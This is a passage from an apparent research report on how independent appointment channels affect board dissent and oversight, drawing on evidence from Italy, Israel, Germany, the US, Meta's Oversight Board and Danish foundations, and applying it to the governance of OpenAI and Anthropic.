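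More dissent does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Share prices fell by an average of 0.7% around the announcement of a vote against a proposal, and by 1% when the dissenter was a minority director. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that investors trusted the minority directors and sold shares because the company had ignored them. Investors may just as well have been reacting to the conflict itself, or to other bad news released at the same time. When independent directors resigned in protest, prices rose by 2.7%, perhaps because investors expected changes in management or welcomed the director's departure. The 0.7% and 2.7% figures, which cover all independent directors, are each based on only 19 cases.

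Even a director who owes nothing to management may worry about getting seats on other boards. Marchetti and colleagues describe research by Cassandra Marshall, which found that US directors who resigned in open disputes had a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Being appointed to one board through an independent channel does not protect a director from executives who influence appointments to others.

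### Do boards settle their disputes before the vote?

Recorded dissent is rare almost everywhere, including in the Chinese data that Ma and Khanna studied. A common explanation is that good boards settle disagreements privately, which would make vote counts a poor measure of directors' willingness to oppose management. Testing this requires records of the discussion before the vote, which companies almost never release.

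*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses such records from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held shares, nine of them wholly state-owned. The uncensored minutes cover 402 board and committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read them all, classified 2,459 items and recorded what the directors did about each.

These directors were appointed by ministers, usually the finance minister and one other. By law the chief executive could not be a director, though they attended virtually every meeting. In practice a director's reappointment did not depend on how well the director or the company performed. This is fairly close to an independent appointment channel, at least as far as the chief executive is concerned. Israel's listed companies follow a different rule, which the minutes therefore do not test. They must have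 at least two "external" directors, whose election ordinarily needs the support of shareholders other than the controlling one.

The ministers' appointees hardly ever voted against the chief executive. They rejected 0.9% of management's proposals outright and about 1.5% in part, or roughly one in 40 altogether. On business matters the figure was only 1%. The directors nearly always voted unanimously, and in 99% of decisions they had only one option to consider.

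These numbers show that directors don't regularly vote against a chief executive just because somebody else appointed them. They cannot show whether the appointment channel made any difference, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had no minutes from similar companies where the chief executive helped choose the board. Other features of these companies may have discouraged opposition. Directors earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, so they had little financial reason to work hard. They also needed some connection to the ministers, which could have made them reluctant to oppose a chief executive the ministers liked.

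The minutes partly support the view that boards settle disputes before they vote. Directors often disagreed in discussion, but many in the minority then voted with their colleagues. Boards asked for more information on 8% of items and took the initiative, such as by changing a proposal, on another 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. Most of this activity does not appear in the votes.

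Some of the disagreements, however, ended in management's favour. At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too high. One board insisted on large cuts and made the chief executive write a new budget. At the other, the chief executive told the directors that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved it unchanged. A record of the votes would show the first board opposing its chief executive and the second in full agreement, although both had objected to the budget.

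Boards can also miss an important decision because nobody asks them to vote on it. One chief executive had to find a new strategic partner for the company. He kept the board informed about the negotiations, chose the partner himself and then explained his choice. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Another board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car and what type, and wrote a new policy. Directors were most active on matters such as audits, purchasing and staff benefits. They may have been willing to oppose management mainly where the stakes were lower or the subject was easier to understand.

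A count of votes might have missed the strongest opposition in the minutes. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so. At least two of these departures could have looked voluntary to outsiders, although the board had forced them. In one case, the chief executive had stopped showing the directors some worsening operational figures. The directors agreed among themselves that the company needed someone else, and several told him so. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

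A low refusal rate can therefore come from a strong board as well as a weak one. Suppose the managers at each of two companies consider 100 plans. At the first, they abandon ten because they expect the directors to refuse them, and the directors vote down two of the remaining 90. At the second, the managers put all 100 plans to the vote and the directors reject four. The first board has the lower refusal rate, 2.2% compared with 4%, but it has stopped 12 plans and the second has stopped only four.

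In the Italian results, some of the extra dissent by minority directors may reflect their weak position as well as their independence. Managers have a good reason to negotiate with directors who could block a proposal, but much less reason to negotiate with one or two who will lose the vote anyway. A minority director's objection is therefore more likely to stay unresolved and end up on the record.

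A vote against management is useful evidence that a director was willing to object publicly, but the absence of such votes is much harder to interpret. Changes that management made to a proposal after directors objected, or requests for information that delayed a decision, can be more informative. For instance, most of the delays that Zico Kolter described at OpenAI began with a request for information.

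### When is one dissenter enough?

A single director can ask awkward questions, put an objection in the minutes or resign in public, but rejecting a proposal usually takes a majority of the board. Appointing one director through an independent channel may therefore produce much more dissent without leading the board to reject many more proposals.

In an invented example, a board of nine is considering a bad proposal. Each director who owes their seat to the chief executive has a 5% chance of voting against it, and each director appointed through an independent channel has a 50% chance. For simplicity, directors don't influence each other's votes.

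| Directors from the independent channel | Chance of at least one vote against | Chance that a majority refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 of 9 | 67% | About 0.02% |
| 5 of 9 | 97% | 6% |
| 9 of 9 | Over 99% | 50% |

One independent appointee nearly doubles the chance of recorded dissent, but the proposal still passes almost every time. Even five independent appointees, a majority of the board, usually fail to stop it, because all five have to vote against it unless another director joins them. A board of seven with four such directors, the number that Anthropic's trust can elect, would have about a 10% chance of rejecting the proposal.

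Real directors influence one another, which can change the result greatly. If the five independent appointees discussed the proposal beforehand and always voted together, with a 50% chance of opposing it, the board would refuse about half the time. Discussion could also reduce opposition, as it did in the Israeli minutes when directors who disagreed gave in to the majority.

Some evidence suggests that dissenters encourage each other. In Italy, disputes became more common after 2010, and a smaller share of them involved a single independent director. Marchetti and colleagues suspect that independent and minority-appointed directors were reinforcing one another. But several directors may each have been reacting to the same bad proposal, and they also treat two disputes at one company in the same year as connected. In Israel, disagreement with the chief executive was about 20% more likely for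 each additional director at a meeting. Directors may find it easier to object when more colleagues are present, but larger meetings might also have had more controversial agendas.

### Directors elected by employees in Germany

Germany offers rare evidence on what happens when a group other than shareholders fills a substantial minority of a board. German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints and can dismiss the executives. For decades, the law reserved a third of the board's seats at many companies for workers' representatives. A reform then abolished this requirement for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones.

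Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before the cut-off with companies founded shortly after. The companies chose their founding dates, but were otherwise likely to be similar. Those founded later might still have differed for reasons unrelated to their boards, such as the state of the economy. The researchers therefore checked whether the same gap appeared between older and newer limited liability companies, whose rules on worker representation the reform had not changed.

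Jäger and colleagues found that workers' representation had no effect on wages, even at companies with a lot of freedom to set them, or on the share of income that went to workers. If the representatives had used their seats mainly to fight management for a larger share of the company's income, wages should have been higher at the older companies. Owners might also have invested less if they feared that workers would take the returns, but the older companies invested the same amount or, if anything, more. In an earlier version of the study, they also found no clear effect on profits or debt.

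These results do not show how the workers' representatives voted. They may have argued for higher pay and lost, since the other two-thirds of the board could outvote them. They may also have cared more about other goals, such as keeping a factory open. Jäger and colleagues suggest that the seats let workers bargain over investment, or gave workers and owners a regular way to talk to each other. If so, these directors influenced the company by reaching agreement with management, and counting their dissenting votes would miss that influence.

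The reform changed more than who appointed directors. Workers' representatives have different interests from shareholders' directors, and often know the business from the inside. Many are also employees of the company, so an executive who had no part in electing them might still affect their careers. The German evidence is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an outside body appointed directors with no other connection to the company. But it is evidence against the assumption that directors from outside management's circle will obstruct the business, at least when they hold a third of the seats.

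### Directors nominated by activist shareholders

In the US, the clearest examples of directors whom management did not want are the nominees of activist shareholders, usually hedge funds that buy part of a company and press for changes. The Strategic Management Society's *Activist board members can be a boon for shareholders* reports that activists won 74 seats in the first half of 2024 and 93 in the same period of 2023.

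Activist directors often arrive with a plan for the company, and large changes tend to follow. *The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors* (Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, 2023) identified 1,623 of them in 3,259 activist campaigns from 2004 to 2016. After they joined, companies sold off more businesses, made fewer acquisitions, invested less and paid out more to shareholders. Chief executives also left more often. An earlier version, *Activist directors* (2014), found that chief executives' pay also fell.

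Coles and colleagues found the opposite on pay and investment at companies with co-opted boards. The contrast fits the idea that it matters who appoints overseers.

But activists were more likely to win seats at companies whose shares had done badly or which paid out little to shareholders, and such companies might have changed their strategy and chief executive anyway. The activist also remains a large shareholder who can complain in public, sell its shares or start another campaign, so the new director may not have caused the changes. The 2014 version partly addresses this problem by comparing campaigns that won a board seat with those that did not. Most of the changes were larger when the activist had a seat, which suggests that the directors contributed something, although activists may win seats mainly where the case for change is strongest.

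The changes seem to have benefited shareholders, at least on average, but may have harmed other people. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Activist-appointed Directors*, found that companies gained more value after appointing independent directors nominated by activists than after appointing other directors. The Strategic Management Society describes research by Brian Connelly and three colleagues that linked activist directors to short-sighted management and to more reports of harm to people other than shareholders, such as employees or customers.

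Both findings could be correct, because a director can be independent of the chief executive and still favour the people who nominated them. A hedge fund that plans to sell its shares within a few years has little reason to care about damage that appears after the sale. Its nominee may readily dismiss a chief executive who wastes money but hesitate to support one who wants to delay a profitable product for safety reasons. If an overseer has a public purpose, the appointer's aims therefore matter as much as the appointer's independence from management.

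## What keeps an independent appointment channel independent?

Executives who have no formal part in choosing an overseer can still regain influence. They may have picked the overseeing body's first members, or the body may consult them about new ones. They may control the renewal of overseers' terms, their removal or changes to the rules, and they can leave seats empty or offer overseers jobs. Most of these weaknesses have appeared at older institutions, including Meta's Oversight Board, US inspectors general and the foundations that control many of Denmark's largest companies.

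### Choosing the first members

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board cannot dismiss an executive, but under its charter (2023) it can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and Meta must comply unless that would break the law.

A new body has no members to elect others, so someone outside it has to choose the first ones. Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) explains that the company chose four co-chairs, who then worked with it to select 16 more members. According to Computer Weekly's *Facebook announces oversight board members*, the co-chairs were two US law professors, a former official of the Organization of American States and a former prime minister of Denmark. Facebook therefore had a say in choosing all 20 of the first members.

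Meta's direct role in choosing members later ended. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members now finds and interviews candidates, the full board votes on them, and the trustees who run the board's finances formally appoint them. Members can serve for at most nine years, so everyone who joined in May 2020 must leave by 2029. By then they will have helped choose many of their successors, and Westphal and Zajac's research suggests that directors favour people like themselves.

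A company could avoid this by asking several outside organisations to name one founding member each. It could also give founding members a single short term and no vote on their replacements. Outside organisations may know little about the company's work, though, and a founding group that leaves together takes its experience with it.

The Oversight Board's record suggests that a body can criticise the company that picked its first members. It has issued more than 200 rulings on individual posts, according to Quartz (2026). In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections and an Instagram account called "No Kings", which shares its name with a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. But losing a dispute over a post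 does Meta little harm, so the record is weaker evidence of whether such a board could stop a profitable product.

### Consulting executives about successors

Meta may still propose candidates for the Oversight Board, as any member of the public may. When the board renewed several members and appointed a new co-chair, Evelyn Aswad, it said that Meta had taken no part in either process. This is the board's own account, but because it is public, others can try to check it.

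Executives sometimes know useful things about a candidate, such as a conflict of interest that an outsider would miss. An overseeing body can learn these things without giving executives a veto by inviting written comments on a shortlist and disclosing that it did so. However, a serious warning may arrive after the body has come to favor a candidate. No study in this area isolates the effect of consultation. The closest evidence comes from Guo and Masulis, who found that boards responded more to poor results after chief executives left nominating committees, but a committee seat gives an executive much more influence than a chance to comment.

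### Short terms that the company can end

The Oversight Board's members have strong protection, much more than its trustees do. Members who have fulfilled their contracts automatically get another term, and the trustees cannot remove a member over a content decision. But Meta appoints the trustees and names their chair, and the trustees can reject candidates for the board, approve its budget and remove members who break its code of conduct.

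Under Facebook's original *Oversight Board Trust* agreement (2019), trustees ordinarily served for five years. Facebook could tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason, but only during about six months around the end of a term. The current agreement (Oversight Board, 2025) has shorter terms and longer periods in which Meta can do this.

| Rules | Length of term | Months in which Meta can end it without cause | Share of the term |
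|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 months | About 6 | 10% |
| December 2025, first term | 24 months | 6 | 25% |
| December 2025, renewed term | 36 months | 18 | 50% |

The last row counts the first twelve months and the last six. (The agreement prints "six" and "twelve" run together for the opening period, apparently because an amendment replaced one with the other. If six is correct, the share is a third.)

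If a trustee approves a budget or a new member that Meta dislikes, Meta may therefore never have to wait long before it can end that trustee's appointment. Trustees can take this power into account even if Meta never uses it.

The usual remedy is one long term with no renewal. Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese independent directors dissented more once they could not serve again, which is some evidence for the remedy. But a single long term also keeps a poor overseer in place for years and forces out a good one. Automatic renewal, which the Oversight Board uses for its members, preserves experience but does not remove people who attend every meeting and never object.

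### Removal, and what happened to the inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and misconduct inside US federal agencies. The president nominates those at cabinet departments and other large agencies, and the Senate confirms them. At many smaller agencies, the agency's head appoints the inspector general. Presidential appointment takes the choice away from the department head, but the president also chose the department head and may be embarrassed by what the inspector general uncovers.

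On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither.

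Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, according to CBS News. She still refused to reinstate them. Government Executive (2025) reports her reasoning that the missing notice broke a statute but did not cause the kind of extraordinary harm that would justify reinstatement. Even if she had reinstated them, Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

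Reyes postponed the question of back pay because the Supreme Court was about to consider a related case on the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had stopped presidents from removing such officials at will. In a separate ruling the same day, the court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case. Bomboy (2026) calls that ruling narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

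The decision left open which lower-ranking officials Congress can still protect. A district judge soon upheld protections for "inferior officers" (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*). In October another judge ruled for a dismissed prosecutor who relied on civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Neither case settles the position of inspectors general, whose own lawsuit was still open in August 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*).

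The president needs the Senate's consent to appoint an inspector general at a large agency but can remove one alone. The duty to notify Congress of a removal was meant to make up for this, but it gave inspectors general little protection because nobody reinstated them when the president ignored it. A company can write a stronger rule into its charter or contracts, such as one under which a removal takes effect only after an outside arbitrator confirms the stated reason, and the overseer keeps full powers until then.

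Strong protection makes it harder to remove an overseer who is incompetent or abuses the position. America First Legal, an advocacy group that supported Trump's power to remove the inspectors general, argued that reinstating them would make executive officials less accountable. The argument has some force for a president, who answers to voters, but much less for a chief executive, who answers to few people besides the overseer.

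### Changing the rules, cutting the money and leaving seats empty

Changing the Oversight Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. The bylaws are easier to change. Meta can rewrite the articles on its own commitments and on how people submit cases after only consulting the board, although taking away one of the board's existing powers requires the consent of two-thirds of its members.

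Requiring the overseers' consent can stop executives from changing the rules, but how well this works depends on who gives the consent. Meta needed the agreement of the trustees then in office to shorten trustees' terms or lengthen the periods in which it can end them. Meta had appointed those trustees, and they agreed, perhaps for good reasons, to rules that made trustees easier to remove. An outside party with no seat at stake, such as a court or an attorney general, would protect rules like these better, though requiring anyone else's consent also makes mistakes harder to correct.

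Meta can also pressure the Oversight Board through its budget. Meta cannot take back money it has already given to the trust, but it decides how much to give next. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had reduced its funding significantly and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases. The following month, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced enough money for the board to operate through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had added $13 million.

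The board's criticism of Meta that October suggests the threat had not silenced it. An endowment large enough to last for decades would remove the threat, but it would cost a lot at the start and would keep funding the body even if it stopped being useful.

Meta can leave seats on the trust empty without changing the rules. The trust can have six individual trustees, but Meta need not fill a vacancy while at least three remain. A drop from six trustees to three reduces the number needed for a majority from four to two. If fewer than three remain and Meta appoints nobody within 90 days, a trustee can ask a court to make an appointment.

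A company could apply that kind of deadline to every seat, at the risk of hurried appointments. It could also let the remaining independent directors cast the votes of an empty seat until someone fills it. That rule would have kept Anthropic's trust at four of seven votes on the company's board in 2026, instead of letting it fall to three of six.

### Jobs for former overseers

Overseers may hope for a later job as well as another term. Lin (2021) examined professional relationships between controlling shareholders and formally independent directors, and found them far more common than people usually recognise. These relationships do not prove that anyone voted differently, since a controlling shareholder might hire a former director because the two worked well together.

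OpenAI hired one of its overseers, Fidji Simo, as an executive in 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in 2026. A cooling-off period, during which a former overseer cannot work for the company, would make such an offer less tempting. It would work well only if it also covered consulting and investments. It would also shrink the pool of candidates, especially in AI, where many of the people who understand the technology expect to work for one of a few companies at some point.

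### Danish foundations that choose their own members

Letting overseers choose their own successors could keep executives out of every stage of appointment. Denmark's industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that control ordinary businesses, have long worked this way. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report that these foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies. Only a foundation's board can remove its members, and their pay does not depend on the company's profits.

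On average, the companies under such boards seem to do well, although we might expect the boards to become lazy because they have neither shareholders to satisfy nor money to gain. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several European countries and the US, concludes that this form of ownership is financially sustainable, but warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted". Some of the data may leave out foundations that ruined their companies long ago, which would make this form of ownership look more successful than it is.

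*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues) found that foundations keep their companies for a long time and that these companies replace their managers less often. Low turnover could come from patience with projects that take years to pay off, or from boards that tolerate poor managers. Testing whether dismissals follow bad results, as Guo and Masulis did in the US, would help distinguish these explanations.

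The foundations differ in how closely they are tied to their companies. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a study of 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, defines "managerial distance" as the extent to which a foundation's identity is separate from its company's. Its hypothesis is that distance, within limits, helps the foundation's board judge the company more objectively. A board that is too remote may not know what to ask.

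OpenAI's Foundation has little of this separation from OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. Anthropic's trust is more separate from its company, and no company executive is a trustee.

Foundations can also grow more distant from their founders as they age. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) estimates that founders and their families are no longer active in about half of the largest Danish foundations. AI companies are too young for this to have happened. The law may also require some board members to be independent of the founder.

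Danish boards face some outside pressure. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* describes a national code under which they follow its recommendations on matters such as diversity and reporting, or explain why they have not. Courts or regulators supervise foundations in many countries, but IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that enforcement varies. The Danish evidence therefore supports self-perpetuating boards with some public supervision. It covers profits and stability, but does not show whether such boards would give up profits to protect the public.

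### Proposals for directors, ethics boards and auditors

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2017), propose that public investors in controlled companies decide, or at least strongly influence, the election or retention of some directors. These "enhanced-independence" directors would play a key role when the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of other investors.

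Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes and wants to drop a director who blocked a deal between the founder and the company. Ordinarily the founder can do it alone. If a removal also needs a majority of the other 40%, investors with just over 20% of the votes can save the director. Strampelli (2021), in *How to Enhance Directors’ Independence at Controlled Companies*, accepts the basic idea and develops it by comparing countries.

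Sceptics can reply that independent directors have achieved little. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Directors as a Handy Political Tool* (2013) calls the evidence that independent boards improve performance or reduce misconduct inconclusive at best. But most of that evidence concerns directors whom management or a controlling shareholder could help choose, which is the problem Bebchuk and Hamdani want to solve. The Italian evidence is closer to their proposal and supports it, since minority directors were found to improve compliance where ordinary independent directors did not.

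Delaware has since moved the other way. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on the proposal and examine how investors can protect themselves from controllers. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, they explain that a recent Delaware law usually lets a controller get a conflicted deal approved by two independent directors whom the controller selected for the purpose. The exception is when the controller is buying out the other shareholders.

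For AI safety, the proposal has the same weakness as activist directors, because public investors may want a risky model released as much as the founders do. The same voting rule could work with a different appointer, such as a body with a safety mandate, but someone would have to choose that body.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats membership as one of five choices a company has to make about a board. The others are the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. Meta's Oversight Board shows why these other choices matter. Its rulings on posts are binding but its policy recommendations are not, and Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 it received between 2020 and 2025.

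Schuett and colleagues offer a set of options instead of a single design. That suits companies with different structures, but it also lets executives choose the weakest option at each step. Publishing the reasons for each choice would make weak choices easier to spot but would not prevent them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses similar conflicts in audits of AI developers. It recommends independent third-party auditors, with public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. Because many AI experts own shares in AI companies, it would bar only lead auditors from direct holdings in the company they audit, and require others to disclose theirs. A stricter ban would remove more conflicts but leave fewer experts eligible to audit.

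These rules reduce an auditor's ties to the company, but by themselves they don't stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor without such ties. The Gujarat experiment supports having a regulator or an independent pool assign auditors to AI developers, though someone with enough expertise would also have to check the auditors' work, as happened in Gujarat. A company might fairly object that an assigned auditor could leak its secrets, so it would need some right to challenge an assignment on narrow grounds, with somebody else deciding the challenge.

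### What independence costs

An independent overseer may know less about the organization. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that executives share less information with tough boards, and outsiders also start with fewer contacts among the staff. The Oversight Board depends on Meta for much of its information, and Meta can decline a request if it decides the board does not reasonably need the information. Some critics of independent directors argue that expertise is worth more than independence.

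The two qualities multiply each other:

*Chance of an objection = chance of noticing the problem × chance of objecting once it is noticed*

The figures below are invented.

| Overseer | Notices the problem | Objects once it is noticed | Chance of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with close ties to the executive | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Independent generalist | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Independent generalist with expert staff | 80% | 80% | 64% |

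Replacing the expert with an independent generalist gains almost nothing here, because the generalist misses most problems. Giving the generalist expert staff helps much more, provided the staff do not depend on the executive for their jobs. The staff cost money, and using them can slow decisions.

Outside appointers also have their own aims. A president may want inspectors general who go easy on the administration, and a self-perpetuating board may want pleasant colleagues. Dividing the appointments among bodies with different aims stops any one of them from filling the whole board, but it can produce factions, or a deadlock that lets the executive carry on as before.

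### The weak points at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Weak point | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| First members | Altman helped negotiate the new board in 2023 | Anthropic chose the first five trustees |
| Successors | Sitting directors elect them, and Altman is one | Trustees elect them "in consultation with" Anthropic |
| Terms | State agreements set no term for the safety committee's chair | One year, renewable |
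| Removal | Altman made directors' departure a condition of his return in 2023 | Trust's rules undisclosed as of October 2026 |
| Changing the rules | Two attorneys general must get notice of some changes | Founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust |
| Empty seats | Second Foundation-only director joined weeks before the deadline | One trustee seat empty; one company board seat empty for at least five months |
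| Later jobs | Simo became an executive | Cuéllar became an executive |
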